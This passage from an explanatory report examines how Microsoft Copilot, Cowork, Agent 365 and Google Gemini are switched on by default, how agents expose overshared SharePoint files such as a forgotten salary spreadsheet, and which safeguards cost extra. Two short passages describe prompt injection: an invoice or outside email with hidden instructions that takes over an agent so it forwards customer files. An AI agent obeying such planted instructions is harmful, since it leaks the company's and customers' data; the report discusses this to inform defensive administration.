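| The same purchases | January 2020 | Normal settings page, autumn 2024 | Nearly 5 years |
| Teams | 2017 | Automatic renewal of active teams, by October 2019 | Over 2 years |
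| Copilot | March 2023 | SharePoint clean-up tools included in the licence, early 2025 | Nearly 2 years |

The last gap is partly about price, because customers could already buy some of the clean-up tools. Still, only the first control on purchases arrived on time. Administrators knew the date in advance, could all see the problem and wanted a simple off switch. Oversharing is much harder to protest about beforehand, since few organisations know which of their files are open to too many people.

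### A salary file that nobody found

Copilot can open only what the user could already open, but it is far better than most employees at finding things. Microsoft said in September 2025 that gaps such as sites with overly wide permissions "become amplified".

Suppose a payroll manager at a company of 600 people created a SharePoint site for a pay review in 2019. Two department heads needed access, so the manager took the quickest route and made the site public, which in SharePoint means open to all staff. The manager uploaded a spreadsheet of salaries, finished the review and later left the company. All 600 employees have had permission to open the spreadsheet ever since, though only the manager and the two department heads ever knew it was there.

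An ordinary search could have turned it up, if somebody had typed the right words and looked through the results. Say each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stumbling on the file in a year. The chance that at least one of the 600 does so is then about 6 per cent. Now the company gets an agent. The clerk asks it what the company spends on staff in the warehouse, and the agent searches everything the clerk may open, finds the spreadsheet and answers with names and figures. If each employee's chance rises to 1 in 200, the chance that somebody sees the salaries within a year is about 95 per cent. The permission has not changed at all. (These chances are invented, but they show why a file can be safe for years and then suddenly not be.)

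In November 2024, Business Insider reported that some customers had deployed Copilot and then discovered that employees could read an executive's inbox or sensitive personnel files. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024), this happened because some IT departments had chosen "allow all" for systems such as HR software instead of selecting the right people. *Microsoft moves to stop M365 Copilot from 'oversharing' data* (Finnegan, 2024) lists other causes, including public sites, sharing options that favour the whole organisation, and sensitive files that aren't labelled as such. Some companies' sites hold millions of files, too many to check one by one.

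An administrator has several ways to deal with the salary file, and they don't all close it:

- A site access review asks the site's owner to check who has access. This works if there is an owner and the owner replies. Here the owner has left, so the administrator would first have to find a new one.
- Restricted access control limits the site to a chosen group. This does close the file, but it may also lock out someone who needs it.
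- Restricted content discovery keeps the site out of Copilot's answers and wider searches but leaves the permissions alone. Anyone who has the link can still open the spreadsheet, and Microsoft makes an exception for users who recently interacted with the content.

Hiding a site is much quicker than repairing its permissions, and it is a sensible first step before a launch. But it again relies on nobody finding the file, and it depends on the vendor keeping the tool. Microsoft will retire an older tool, Restricted SharePoint Search, by 31 January 2027, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and customers who used it to limit Copilot's results instead of repairing permissions will need a replacement.

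### Which clean-up tools come with the licence

Tenants had few of these tools in 2023, when, by Redmond's account, "dead and dying sites were endemic". The tools have improved since then, though Redmond adds that Microsoft's changes are hard to track.

Most of the SharePoint tools belong to the SharePoint Advanced Management package. In late 2024 it cost $3 per user per month as part of a larger product, and Microsoft promised to start including it with Copilot in early 2025. Many customers expected a separate licence to appear in their tenants. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Tenants Benefit from SharePoint Advanced Management* (2025), no such licence appeared, because Microsoft's software checks whether the tenant has Copilot and, if it does, makes some of the features available.

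Microsoft provides most of the package's tools to any organisation where at least one user has a Copilot licence. At 2024 prices, a company with 1,000 users would have paid $3,000 a month for the package, or $30 a month for one Copilot licence. A company could buy a single licence and spend some months using the tools on its files before giving Copilot to everyone else.

| Included once one user has a Copilot licence | Needs something more |
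|---|---|
| Reports on who can open which sites and files | Reports on sensitivity labels (the more expensive E5 or G5 subscription) |
| Reviews by site owners | Limits on which outside apps may create sites (a paid add-on) |
| Both ways of restricting a site | |
| Policies for inactive and ownerless sites | |

The tools have also become easier to use. In November 2026 Microsoft made its SharePoint Admin Agent generally available. An administrator can ask it in plain language for a prioritized list of overshared sites. This could save a small IT team a lot of searching, but someone who knows the business still has to decide, for example, whether a warehouse supervisor should see the staff rota but not pay records.

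The included tools are also unavailable to organisations that have no Copilot licence and connect another company's agent to their SharePoint files. These organisations face much the same oversharing problem but have to pay for the package.

### A clean-up or a new cost?

The surveys offer some support for the view that bundled agents forced organisations to do a job they had put off for years. They also offer some support for the view that vendors created a risk and left their customers to pay for removing it.

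The most useful survey is by Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm. Of the 132 IT leaders it surveyed in June 2024, 40 per cent said that oversharing had made them delay Copilot by three months or more. Finnegan also reports that 64 per cent found that security and information management took significant time and resources during deployment. More than a quarter had upgraded their licences to get some of Microsoft's Purview tools, so Microsoft earned money from fixing part of the problem. Gartner's *The State of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) found that security took more effort than organisations had expected.

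Few organisations deployed Copilot widely in 2024. Goss, Cain and Roth (2024) report in *Copilot for Microsoft 365* that 60 per cent of Gartner's respondents were running pilots, and only 6 per cent had finished one and were moving to a large deployment. Moore (2025) reports in *Gartner* that 40 per cent of 187 leaders in another Gartner survey were still piloting Copilot a year later. Oversharing was one reason, and many also doubted that Copilot was worth the price.

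Newer figures come from companies that sell clean-up products. CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that 66 per cent of 279 surveyed decision-makers, most of them in the United States, had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears about confidential SharePoint data. ShareGate, a competitor, found that 93 per cent of organisations had deployed Copilot fully or partly (HRD's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*). Both results can be right if most organisations that delayed went ahead later, though the surveys may also have reached different kinds of company.

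Nearly one in three organisations in ShareGate's survey said AI had exposed sensitive data. In the UK, 26 per cent of IT leaders said AI tools had brought up sensitive internal data, even though 97 per cent were confident in their rules for managing Microsoft 365, IT Brief New Zealand reported. These figures are self-reported, and the survey's sponsor sells a remedy, so it benefits from alarming answers.

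Concentric AI, another vendor, found that Copilot had accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025). That count covers all use of confidential data, whether by a payroll manager who asks about payroll or a clerk who shouldn't see it, so it doesn't measure leaks.

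An agent can increase the risk of exposure even when permissions stay the same. In the salary example, it raised the chance of exposure from 6 to 95 per cent. A ShareGate executive said in a press release carried by the Manchester Times that "AI and Copilot didn't create the governance problem. They exposed it." This is true of the permissions, but a company that had lived with the lower risk for seven years could fairly say that the agent gave it a new problem.

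Money spent on tighter permissions is still useful if the company never uses an agent. A thief who steals a clerk's password can open whatever the clerk can, and may have a search tool too, so tighter permissions limit the damage. Without the agent, many companies would probably have continued to do nothing about permissions, as they had since they first set up shared folders. Gartner's *Evolve Your Microsoft 365 Governance for the Generative AI Age* (2024) found that interest in Copilot was leading organisations to rethink how they managed the whole suite.

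Surveys suggest that many organisations deployed Copilot before they had finished cleaning up their file permissions. In CoreView's survey, 63 per cent of organisations postponed or limited their reviews of who has access because these took too long, and 46 per cent struggled to get employees to complete them. In ShareGate's survey, nearly eight in ten respondents were at least moderately concerned about AI reaching content whose permissions nobody had recently reviewed. Both surveys measure effort and worry, so a count of overshared files before and after a clean-up would be better evidence.

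Organisations could delay giving Copilot full access to their files by not buying more paid licences, which cost $30 per user per month in 2024. Having to buy licences gave them some of the pause that a new supplier's contract would have. When Microsoft adds an agent to licences a company has already paid for, as it did with the SharePoint preview in June 2026, doing nothing no longer delays the agent's arrival. The company has about a month to find Microsoft's message and opt out.

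## What do the suites switch on today, and who can switch it off?

Administrators can turn off most of the AI features that arrive in an office suite, if they know about them and hold the right role. The table lists what customers had on 5 December 2026 if they had never made a choice. "Copilot" in the last column means a paid Copilot licence.

| Feature | Default | Who can change it | Licence needed |
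|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: agents in Copilot | On | AI Administrator | Copilot |
| Microsoft: Researcher and Analyst | On, even where agents are off | AI Administrator, in the agent inventory | Copilot |
| Microsoft: Cowork | Off, but on with new small-business licences bought directly since 19 October 2026 | Global or Billing Administrator | Copilot, plus charges by use |
| Microsoft: web browsing by Cowork | Off | Administrator | Same as Cowork |
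| Microsoft: web search in Copilot | On | Administrator | None beyond the suite (Copilot Chat) |
| Microsoft: Anthropic's models, most countries | On since 7 January 2026 | Global or AI Administrator | Copilot |
| Microsoft: Anthropic's models, EU, EFTA and UK | Off outside the Office programs until 9 December 2026, then on | Global or AI Administrator | Copilot |
| Microsoft: Anthropic's models that keep customer data | Off | Administrator | Copilot, plus charges by use |
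| Microsoft: models run by OpenAI | On since 24 July 2026 for eligible customers | Administrator | Copilot |
| Google: Gemini in Gmail, Drive and other apps | On | Administrator with the Gemini Settings privilege | Turning it off app by app needs Enterprise Standard or Plus, or certain education editions |
| Google: sources that Gemini searches | On | Administrator with the Gemini Settings privilege | Most editions |
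| Google: data access for Gemini Enterprise agents | Allowed | Administrator with the Security privilege | Gemini Enterprise |

Microsoft divides these powers among several roles. An AI Administrator can manage agents and set spending limits, but only a Global or Billing Administrator can choose how the company pays, which is the step that turns Cowork on. When Microsoft introduced its switch for Anthropic's models, only a Global Administrator could use it, although Microsoft advises companies to keep that role for emergencies. By November 2026, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) described the switch as a job for an AI Administrator. One person probably holds every role at a ten-person firm, but at a large company, a security officer who wants something off may have to persuade a colleague before the deadline.

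### Two agents that stay on

According to Microsoft, employees can use only the agents that the administrator allows and that they have installed or received from IT, so "on" doesn't mean that every agent in Microsoft's catalogue is running. An administrator has to approve the invoice agent before the clerk can publish it to the whole company. If the clerk only shares it with a few colleagues, the administrator can see and block it, but usually only after people have started using it.

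An administrator who wants no agents at all has to make more than one change. Since 15 December 2025, turning agents off no longer removes Researcher, which gathers information and writes reports, or Analyst, which works through data. Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025) explained that both disappear from the side menu for affected staff but stay available under Tools. Microsoft said the change reflected customer feedback and kept people from losing basic tools. Administrators can still block each agent separately in the agent inventory.

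There is an opt-out, but it isn't where most people would look. Suppose an administrator turned agents off for everyone in the summer of 2025, when that setting also covered Researcher and Analyst. Microsoft later narrowed the setting so that it no longer covered those two. Unless the administrator read the notice that November, staff would have regained both agents while the main setting still showed "No users".

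Companies also need to decide separately whether to allow web search. Microsoft says that if a company sets no policy, Copilot can search the web for both paying users and users of the free Copilot Chat, unless the company has already turned off a broader group of optional online features.

### Cowork and its bill

Microsoft took the opposite approach with Cowork, the agent that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and kept it off by default when it released it worldwide on 16 June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, the Copilot licence includes Researcher, Analyst and the agents that employees make with a simple builder for a fixed monthly fee. Cowork requires the same licence plus credits, which cost one cent each. The price of a task depends on the model, the information Cowork retrieves, the tools it uses and how long it runs.

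Microsoft presented the default as giving administrators control over when to turn Cowork on, who gets it and how much they can spend. Cost probably explains the default better than risk does. This is an inference from how the setting works and how it has changed, and Microsoft hasn't confirmed it.

Turning on Cowork involves no separate safety step. Microsoft tells administrators to enable usage-based billing to give staff access, and the standard setup then covers everyone in the organisation unless someone narrows it.

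Cowork was also more open during the preview, before Microsoft charged for it. Microsoft told administrators in *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* that staff could install Cowork themselves if their tenant had joined Frontier and allowed Microsoft's own agents. Frontier is Microsoft's programme for early features. Only tenants in the EU had to enable Cowork explicitly, because of where the data went. Tenants chose to join Frontier, so the preview is weak evidence about how Microsoft would treat ordinary customers.

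Better evidence came in the autumn, when Microsoft began to set up the billing itself. According to a notice to administrators, copied in DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026), new purchases of Copilot Business, the version for small firms, would include usage-based billing from 19 October if the customer bought directly from Microsoft. Microsoft creates the payment account and a spending policy, which gives the customer access to Cowork. Until Microsoft could charge these customers automatically, it had waited for them to turn Cowork on themselves. *Microsoft To Enable Usage-Based Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026) reports that Nicole Dezen, who runs Microsoft's partner business, said the change would mean less "billing friction".

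Caution may still have played some part in June, since Cowork does more on its own than a chat assistant and some of its data protections were still to come. But if risk had been the main reason, Microsoft would more likely have opened Cowork first to large companies with security teams. Copilot Business is for organisations with up to 300 seats. Tenants with the full Microsoft 365 Copilot licence don't get the automatic billing, according to *Copilot Spending Policies* (Heil, 2026). Large firms therefore still have to ask for Microsoft's most independent agent, which small firms get by default.

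Heil, a consultant who helps companies manage Copilot, points out that the automatic policy applies to the whole tenant, so a firm that buys five more seats also gives Cowork to the staff who already had Copilot Business. Microsoft does not change a spending policy that the firm had already set. The automatic policy also covers "future eligible services", so a purchase in November could turn on an agent that Microsoft releases the following March.

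The default limit of 4,000 credits per user per month comes to about $40. Heil calculates that a firm with 100 users could run up $4,000 a month, and a firm with the full 300 seats could reach $12,000. The limit also helps safety somewhat, because an agent stops when it runs out of credits. But it doesn't restrict which files the agent opens, and finding the salary folder would use very few credits.

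Some customers may have trouble using the spending limit to turn Cowork off. Setting it to zero should stop the charges, but Heil passes on one administrator's report that the settings page would not accept zero and required at least 2,000 credits per user. This is only one report, but a firm that wants Cowork off should check that its setting worked, or leave its staff out of the spending policy.

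In companies that haven't enabled the billing, the pressure to do so will come from employees. In September, Asböck's *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model* (2026) reported that Microsoft would show Cowork and two other usage-billed tools, Code and Autopilot, to everyone, including people who couldn't use them. Microsoft now plans to do this for licensed users from the end of January 2027, according to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates*. Employees who see Cowork in the menu can ask for it, and the administrator will have to respond to the request.

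These requests could improve safety practice, because somebody has to look at each one and decide whether the person needs the agent. However, Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* describes a form that shows the administrator the requested app, the person's licence and their current spending policy. The administrator can use this information to decide whether the company can afford the request, but not to find out what the clerk's account can open.

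### Outside models as a test of defaults

Microsoft's handling of models from Anthropic and OpenAI shows more clearly how it chooses defaults, because it made similar decisions several times in a year under different conditions. Each time, the customer's choice was whether to accept another subprocessor.

In January 2026 Anthropic's models came on in most of the world but stayed off in the EU, the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and the UK. Government customers in the United States had no switch. The likely reason in Europe was that Anthropic's models ran outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA.

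Some European customers had already agreed to use the models under Anthropic's own terms. Microsoft ended that arrangement and says these customers had to opt in again because the new switch was off by default. This cautious default caused them some inconvenience.

In Europe, the general setting for Anthropic's models stayed off by default, but from 4 May a narrower setting for the Office programs was on for the tenants that got the notice. It covered Excel and PowerPoint at first, with Word to follow in the summer. Microsoft says tenants created after 25 March had it on from the start. This made the European position confusing, because people could be using Anthropic's models in Excel while the general setting was off.

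The data protection had not changed by then. The models still ran outside the EU Data Boundary, although Microsoft would not store customer data outside the boundary, according to the notice copied by itelio. An administrator who found the models off in January and assumed in May that they still were would have been wrong about two of the most widely used programs in the suite.

The rest of Copilot is due to follow on 9 December. If a tenant in the EU, EFTA or the UK has never chosen a setting, Microsoft will turn the models on for all users. What happens to the others depends on what they chose:

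- "No users" stays off.
- "Specific users and groups" stays limited to those people.
- "All users" stays on.
- The option that allowed the models only in the Office programs disappears, and those tenants move to "All users".

The last item affects administrators who compromised by keeping the models in Excel and PowerPoint but out of the rest of Copilot, where the models could work on emails. Some will have done this on purpose, for instance because their staff use those two apps mostly for figures they would publish anyway. erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) warns that these organisations will move to "All users" unless they pick something else first. As with Researcher and Analyst, an administrator's earlier choice ends up covering more than it did when they made it. An administrator who turned off the narrower setting in the spring should also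 check that the general one is now set to "No users".

Microsoft's announcements did not make this easy to follow. On 5 November, Lamanna (2026) wrote in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that the setting was disabled by default in the EU and EFTA, that organisations could turn it on at any time, and that more details would follow. Lamanna leads Copilot at Microsoft, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the models would stay off unless an organisation turned them on. Nine days later, Topedia Blog explained that the models would turn on automatically.

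Microsoft kept the setting for OpenAI-run models off for a much shorter time. Copilot had always used OpenAI's models, but Microsoft ran them on its own computers. In July 2026, it added the option to use models that OpenAI runs itself, which Microsoft said would give customers new models sooner. In *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), Microsoft told administrators on 9 July that the setting was off and would turn on automatically for eligible customers on 24 July unless they selected "No users".

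An administrator who selects "No users" keeps the company's prompts off OpenAI's own computers. The OpenAI models that Microsoft runs stay in Copilot, so staff will probably still see the name GPT in the menu. Microsoft was also due to run its own version of GPT-5.6, the first model under the new arrangement. For many companies, refusing would therefore mainly have meant waiting for that version, although Microsoft warned that some Copilot features might be unavailable.

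| | General setting first off | Switches itself on | Time off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, most countries | Not at all (30 days' notice) | 7 January 2026 | None |
| OpenAI, eligible customers | 9 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 15 days |
| Anthropic, EU, EFTA and UK | 8 December 2025 | 9 December 2026 | About a year |

In all three cases, Microsoft ends up turning the models on. "Off by default" was temporary, and how long it lasted seems to have depended on the obstacles to turning them on. A company that wanted the models to stay off needed to select that setting explicitly, because a change to Microsoft's default applies to companies that have not made a choice.

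Some models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, stay off everywhere until an administrator opts in. Both require Anthropic to store customers' data, mostly for up to 30 days, according to *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026). Topedia Blog explains that Microsoft's contract with the customer doesn't cover data stored this way. Microsoft seems willing to turn on another company's model for its customers only when its own contract covers the data. Charges may also matter, since the most capable models use credits.

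### Where the data goes

The country where a model runs matters most to companies with legal or contractual limits on moving data. From 9 December, the country where Anthropic's ordinary models in Copilot run will depend on the customer's region.

| Region | Where Anthropic's models process the data | Default from 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU and EFTA | Inside the EU Data Boundary, once Microsoft has moved the processing | On |
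| UK | In the United States, according to press reports | On |
| Most other countries | Anthropic's data centres, mainly in the United States | On |
| US government clouds | Models not available | No switch |

The row for other countries is based on Directions on Microsoft (2026). This independent analyst firm advised customers there who had any concerns to turn the models off until their questions were answered.

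European customers will get the models along with an improvement, since their prompts will no longer have to leave the region, but the two changes may not happen at the same time. Microsoft's default takes effect on 9 December, while the company has promised only that it will start moving the processing in early December and finish by the end of the year. A hospital in Lyon that must keep its data in Europe should confirm that its processing has moved before letting staff use the models.

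UK customers get the same default on the same day, but without the improvement. The UK is outside the EU Data Boundary, and ChangePilot notes that Microsoft hasn't announced a commitment to process this data in the UK. If the location of the data was the reason for keeping the models off there, that reason still applies. Microsoft may think its contract with Anthropic protects customers well enough, or it may prefer to have one default for the whole region. Either way, British administrators who relied on the old default as a sign that their data stayed nearby can no longer do so.

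For the clerk in the invoice example, none of this changes what an agent can open. It changes which company's computers read the invoices.

### What Google turns on

Google turns nearly everything on by default, including Gemini features in Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Meet, Chat and several other apps. One of these is Workspace Studio, the tool the clerk used to build the invoice agent.

Whether an administrator can turn Gemini off in a single app depends on the company's Workspace edition. Google lists the setting for Enterprise Standard, Enterprise Plus, Education Plus and two education add-ons, but not for the cheaper Business editions. A company with Business Standard therefore can't use it to keep Gemini in Docs but remove it from Gmail. Its administrator can turn off what Google calls smart features, but that removes every Gemini feature in Workspace. Employees can also turn off smart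 features for themselves.

Even companies that have the switch may misunderstand what it does. Google says plainly in its instructions that if an administrator turns Gemini off in Drive, staff can no longer use it there but can still ask Gemini in Gmail about a file in Drive. The setting controls where people can use Gemini, so turning it off in Drive would not keep Gemini away from a salary file stored there.

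A different control, which dates from April 2026, determines where Workspace Intelligence looks for emails, files, meetings and messages relevant to Gemini. According to Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*, administrators can choose which of four sources it searches: Gmail, Drive and Docs, Calendar, and Chat. All four are on by default. Most editions include this control, even the cheapest Business one, so small companies have it too.

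Suppose the clerk asks Gemini what the company spends on warehouse staff. With Drive on as a source, Gemini can search every file the clerk has permission to open and could find the forgotten spreadsheet. With Drive off, Gemini doesn't search those files, but it can still read one that the clerk names or already has open. Turning off the source helps prevent accidental discovery, the main worry with the salary file, but does little to stop a clerk who knows what to look for. Projects in Drive may also stop working.

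Google leaves open the possibility that a source now optional for a feature will become essential to it. A company that restricts that source might then have to choose between the feature and the restriction. The control also doesn't apply to the separate Gemini app or to Google's notebook tool, which have their own settings. Changes can take up to 48 hours to take effect, so the control isn't much use in an emergency.

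Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for agents, has its own default setting, "Allow agent access", according to Google's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents*. It lets staff use the agents and lets the agents request access to any Workspace data. A request doesn't guarantee access, but the default doesn't rule out any kind of data in advance.

Administrators can reverse this. Settings for a particular agent override the general setting, so a company can block all agents and then allow the few it has checked. A careful company does much the same when it buys software, but here someone must first turn the default off. A company can also let staff use the agents while denying Gemini Enterprise any access to Workspace data, which would suit a trial.

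### What an administrator who does nothing gets

If a London design firm with 40 staff buys Copilot Business directly from Microsoft in November 2026 and never changes a setting, its staff will have Copilot's agents, Researcher, Analyst and web search by 10 December, provided Microsoft keeps to its dates. Copilot will be able to send their prompts to Anthropic's models in the United States, and to OpenAI's computers if the firm counts as eligible. Staff will also get Cowork, with a combined limit of about $1,600 a month, and new usage-billed agents as Microsoft releases them.

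A firm of the same size that uses Google's Business Standard gets Gemini in its email, documents and meetings, and Gemini searches all four sources to answer questions. The firm can turn off the searches, but it can't remove Gemini from email while keeping it elsewhere. If the firm also subscribes to Gemini Enterprise, the agents in that product can request whatever they need.

In a larger company with the full Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, doing nothing has a milder result. Staff get the same agents and models, but Cowork stays off until somebody arranges to pay for it, and the models that keep customers' data also stay off. For these features, Microsoft still needs either a way to charge the customer or the customer's permission to step outside the usual contract.

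### How long there is to object

Microsoft usually gives administrators about a month before a default changes.

| Change | Notice or setting appeared | Takes effect | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and Analyst stay on when agents are off | 12 November 2025 | 15 December 2025 | 33 |
| Anthropic's models on in most countries | 8 December 2025 | 7 January 2026 | 30 |
| OpenAI's own service on | 9 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 15 |
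| Billing, and so Cowork, on with direct small-business purchases | 21 September 2026 | 19 October 2026 | 28 |
| Anthropic's models on in the UK | By 10 November 2026 | 9 December 2026 | At least 29 |

Changing a setting takes minutes, but a month is hardly enough time to decide what the setting should be. Even Western Washington University's fastest software review would have taken longer than the 15 days' notice for OpenAI. That period included ten full working days in mid-July, and Microsoft revised the notice on the fifth day. An administrator could have left for a two-week holiday before the setting existed and returned after it was switched on.

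Objecting as a group has given firms more time than the notices have. Many small firms buy Microsoft's software through an IT supplier, and Microsoft had planned to turn on usage-based billing for those purchases on 2 November. *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft moved the date to 1 December and then, after more complaints from suppliers, to some time between January and March 2027. Microsoft also promised the suppliers at least 30 days to test the change first. They had good reason to complain because, according to Heil, they are financially responsible for their customers' usage charges. Firms that bought directly from Microsoft had nobody to complain for them, and their billing started on 19 October as planned.

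Administrators who miss a deadline can still turn off Anthropic's models, agents or Cowork at any time afterward. How much this undoes depends on the feature. If a company turns Cowork off after a week, the damage is at most a week's credits and whatever the agent did in that time. Turning off an outside model can stop further prompts from reaching it, but the prompts staff have already sent were processed somewhere nobody at the company had chosen.

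## Which safeguards come with the agent, and which cost extra or arrive later?

Microsoft gives every business customer some protections for agents and sells the rest. Many of these protections belong to Agent 365, which has a free basic part and a paid licence. Suppose the clerk's company uses Microsoft 365 with Copilot but hasn't bought that licence, and the clerk builds the invoice agent in Copilot Studio. The table, based mainly on Microsoft's licensing FAQ, follows the agent from creation to removal.

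| Stage | What the company already has | What a paid Agent 365 licence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Created | An entry in the agent registry | Ready-made security policies |
| Given an identity | An Entra Agent ID | Rules on when that identity may sign in |
| Shared | Control over who can use the agent | Checks on the access the agent holds |
| Run | Existing file permissions | Limits on its tools, and data loss prevention for agents |
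| Logged | Audit logs and basic usage figures | Detailed usage figures and a map of connected agents |
| Found risky | A manual block | Threat detection and automatic blocking |
| Removed | Manual deletion | Automatic expiry of unused agents |

The free controls mostly let an administrator see an agent and stop it manually, while the paid ones mostly limit what the agent does before an administrator steps in.

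### An identity the company can't refuse

Entra is Microsoft's system for accounts and sign-ins. An Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own record in the company's directory, separate from any person's. An administrator can then tell which agent signed in and block it without locking out the employee who uses it.

Microsoft's *New and improved* says that since July 2026 Copilot Studio has automatically created an Agent ID for every new agent. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* quotes Microsoft's documentation as saying that customers "can no longer opt out at the environment level". An environment is a section of the tenant where people build agents. Another Microsoft page gives May as the starting date. Simform, a software company, reads the documents as meaning that the IDs began to appear in May and became compulsory in July.

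This default is stricter than the macro block or security defaults, which customers could undo. In November 2025 the feature was an optional preview, and Microsoft's *Automatically create Entra agent identities for Copilot Studio agents (preview)* told administrators to select each environment and turn it on. Microsoft went from offering the protection to requiring it in about eight months, whereas the macro block took six years. It could probably move quickly because an Agent ID only adds a record, so requiring it would disrupt few customers' work. Because it blocks nothing, the ID alone does not keep the invoice agent out of the salary folder.

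Older agents are again the last to benefit. Agents created before May might still use an earlier kind of registration, and on 24 August Microsoft began letting companies move them over gradually. Agents that employees make in Agent Builder, the simpler tool inside Copilot, don't get an Agent ID, according to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*.

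Every new Copilot Studio agent has an identity, but Microsoft chose a much looser default for who can create agent blueprints, the templates from which a company creates agent identities. Redmond (2026) reported in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* that from early November any user would be able to create one without an administrative role, unless the administrator turned the setting off. Redmond was glad to have the setting but thought it "absolutely not OK" to turn it on by default.

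### Sharing the agent may share the files

In May 2026 Microsoft let administrators set a default sharing policy for new agents made in Agent Builder. Administrators can let employees share with anyone in the organisation, limit sharing to named people or groups, or block it, according to Collab365's *Microsoft gives tenant admins control over who can receive Copilot agents*. Employees can still pass an agent on as a file that colleagues install in Teams themselves.

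When an employee shares an agent with specific people, Microsoft also gives them access to the SharePoint files tied to it. If a clerk makes an agent that answers questions about supplier contracts and shares it with 12 colleagues, all 12 may now be able to open the contracts, although the clerk only meant to save them some searching. The policy on sharing agents therefore also limits file access, and an administrator who leaves it open to everyone may add to the oversharing that the company is trying to clean up.

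### What the agent may read and send

Many of the data loss prevention rules for a running agent depend on sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential" that people or software attach to files. Hoitingh (2026), who advises companies on data protection, writes in *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* that a company can now stop Copilot and Cowork from processing labelled files and emails, answering prompts that contain sensitive data, and sending such prompts to a web search. Hoitingh adds that the last two need separate policies.

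But a rule about labels wouldn't have protected the forgotten salary spreadsheet if the payroll manager had never labelled it. Microsoft plans to close part of this gap in January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026). The planned control would keep Cowork from using files that Microsoft's software has classified as sensitive, even if they have no label.

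Microsoft also offers a ready-made policy that looks for sensitive information in Copilot prompts. It starts in simulation mode, where it only logs what it finds. If the clerk pastes a customer's bank details into Copilot, the administrator gets a record and Copilot still processes the prompt. Simulation is a sensible way to look for false alarms before blocking anyone's work, but a company gets no protection from the policy until someone switches it to blocking.

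Another control, similar to the macro block, keeps Copilot from processing email from outside or untrusted domains, since an attacker might hide instructions in it. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) scheduled the preview for June 2026 and the full release for early 2027. Like the 2016 macro policy, the control is off until an administrator turns it on. Microsoft has a better reason to leave this one off, because few people needed macros from strangers but nearly everyone gets useful email from outside. A company whose staff use Copilot to handle invoices would have to exempt its suppliers, but a thief would want to send instructions from a supplier's mailbox.

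### Finding a risky agent and removing it

On 17 November 2026 Microsoft moved a feature it calls dynamic agent risk to preview. It combines signals about an agent into one continuously updated assessment, which staff can see in the main admin centre and in Microsoft's security, identity and compliance tools. Previously, one team might have seen an odd sign-in and another an unusual download without either knowing that the same agent was responsible for both.

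What happens next depends on the licence. Suppose an invoice with hidden instructions takes control of the clerk's agent at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and the agent begins forwarding customer files. An administrator with only the free controls can block it in a minute, but may not look until Monday at 9 a.m., 63 hours later. With paid threat detection and a rule that blocks risky agents, it might stop on Friday evening, provided the software recognises the attack and somebody has set up the rule. (The case is invented.)

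Microsoft also sells rules that expire inactive agents and flag those without owners. The free controls let an administrator reassign or delete agents by hand, which is manageable with 20 agents. It is unlikely to happen reliably with the 400 or more that the average registered company had in July. Deleting a Copilot Studio agent also deletes its identity. KBY Technologies recommends that companies export the audit trail first, in case they later need to know what the agent did.

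### Four groups of controls

| On for everyone | Included, but somebody has to configure it | Sold separately | Not yet fully released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry entry for new Copilot Studio agents | Sharing policy for Agent Builder agents | Access policies for agents | Dynamic agent risk (preview) |
| Entra Agent ID for new Copilot Studio agents | Who may create blueprints | Automatic expiry and other lifecycle rules | Block on outside email in Copilot (preview) |
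| Basic usage figures | Blocking, deleting and reassigning agents | Limits on an agent's tools | Exclusion of unlabelled sensitive files from Cowork |
| Audit logs of agent activity | Data loss prevention for Copilot and Cowork, on licences that cover it | Data loss prevention and threat detection for agents | Scanning of files attached to Copilot prompts |

The boundary between free and paid safeguards isn't always clear. Microsoft's FAQ lists audit logs for agent activity as both free and paid without explaining the difference. It also lists the blocking of unapproved agents on employees' computers as free, but then says that some of the tools for this require the more expensive E5 subscription. An administrator should test what the tenant records and blocks before relying on either list.

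The controls that are on for everyone provide information but don't prevent an agent from doing anything. They require little knowledge of the organization using them. A default that expires agents nobody has used for a year would also require little, yet Microsoft charges for expiry rules.

### What the paid controls cost

Agent 365 has a list price of $15 per user per month. Microsoft 365 E7, which costs $99 per user per month, combines it with E5, Copilot and Entra Suite, a set of identity tools. Directions on Microsoft (2026) calculated that E7 costs $15 less per user per month than its parts bought separately. Customers pay for each person who uses, owns or manages an agent that relies on the paid controls, not for each agent.

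The $15 is only part of the cost for large customers, who must already have E5 or two separate security packages. According to schneider.im's *Microsoft Agent 365*, this new condition applies to purchases from 1 June 2026. Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs 1 June 2026* (2026) did not yet include it, although some functions were limited without the other licences. Customers with signed contracts keep their terms until renewal.

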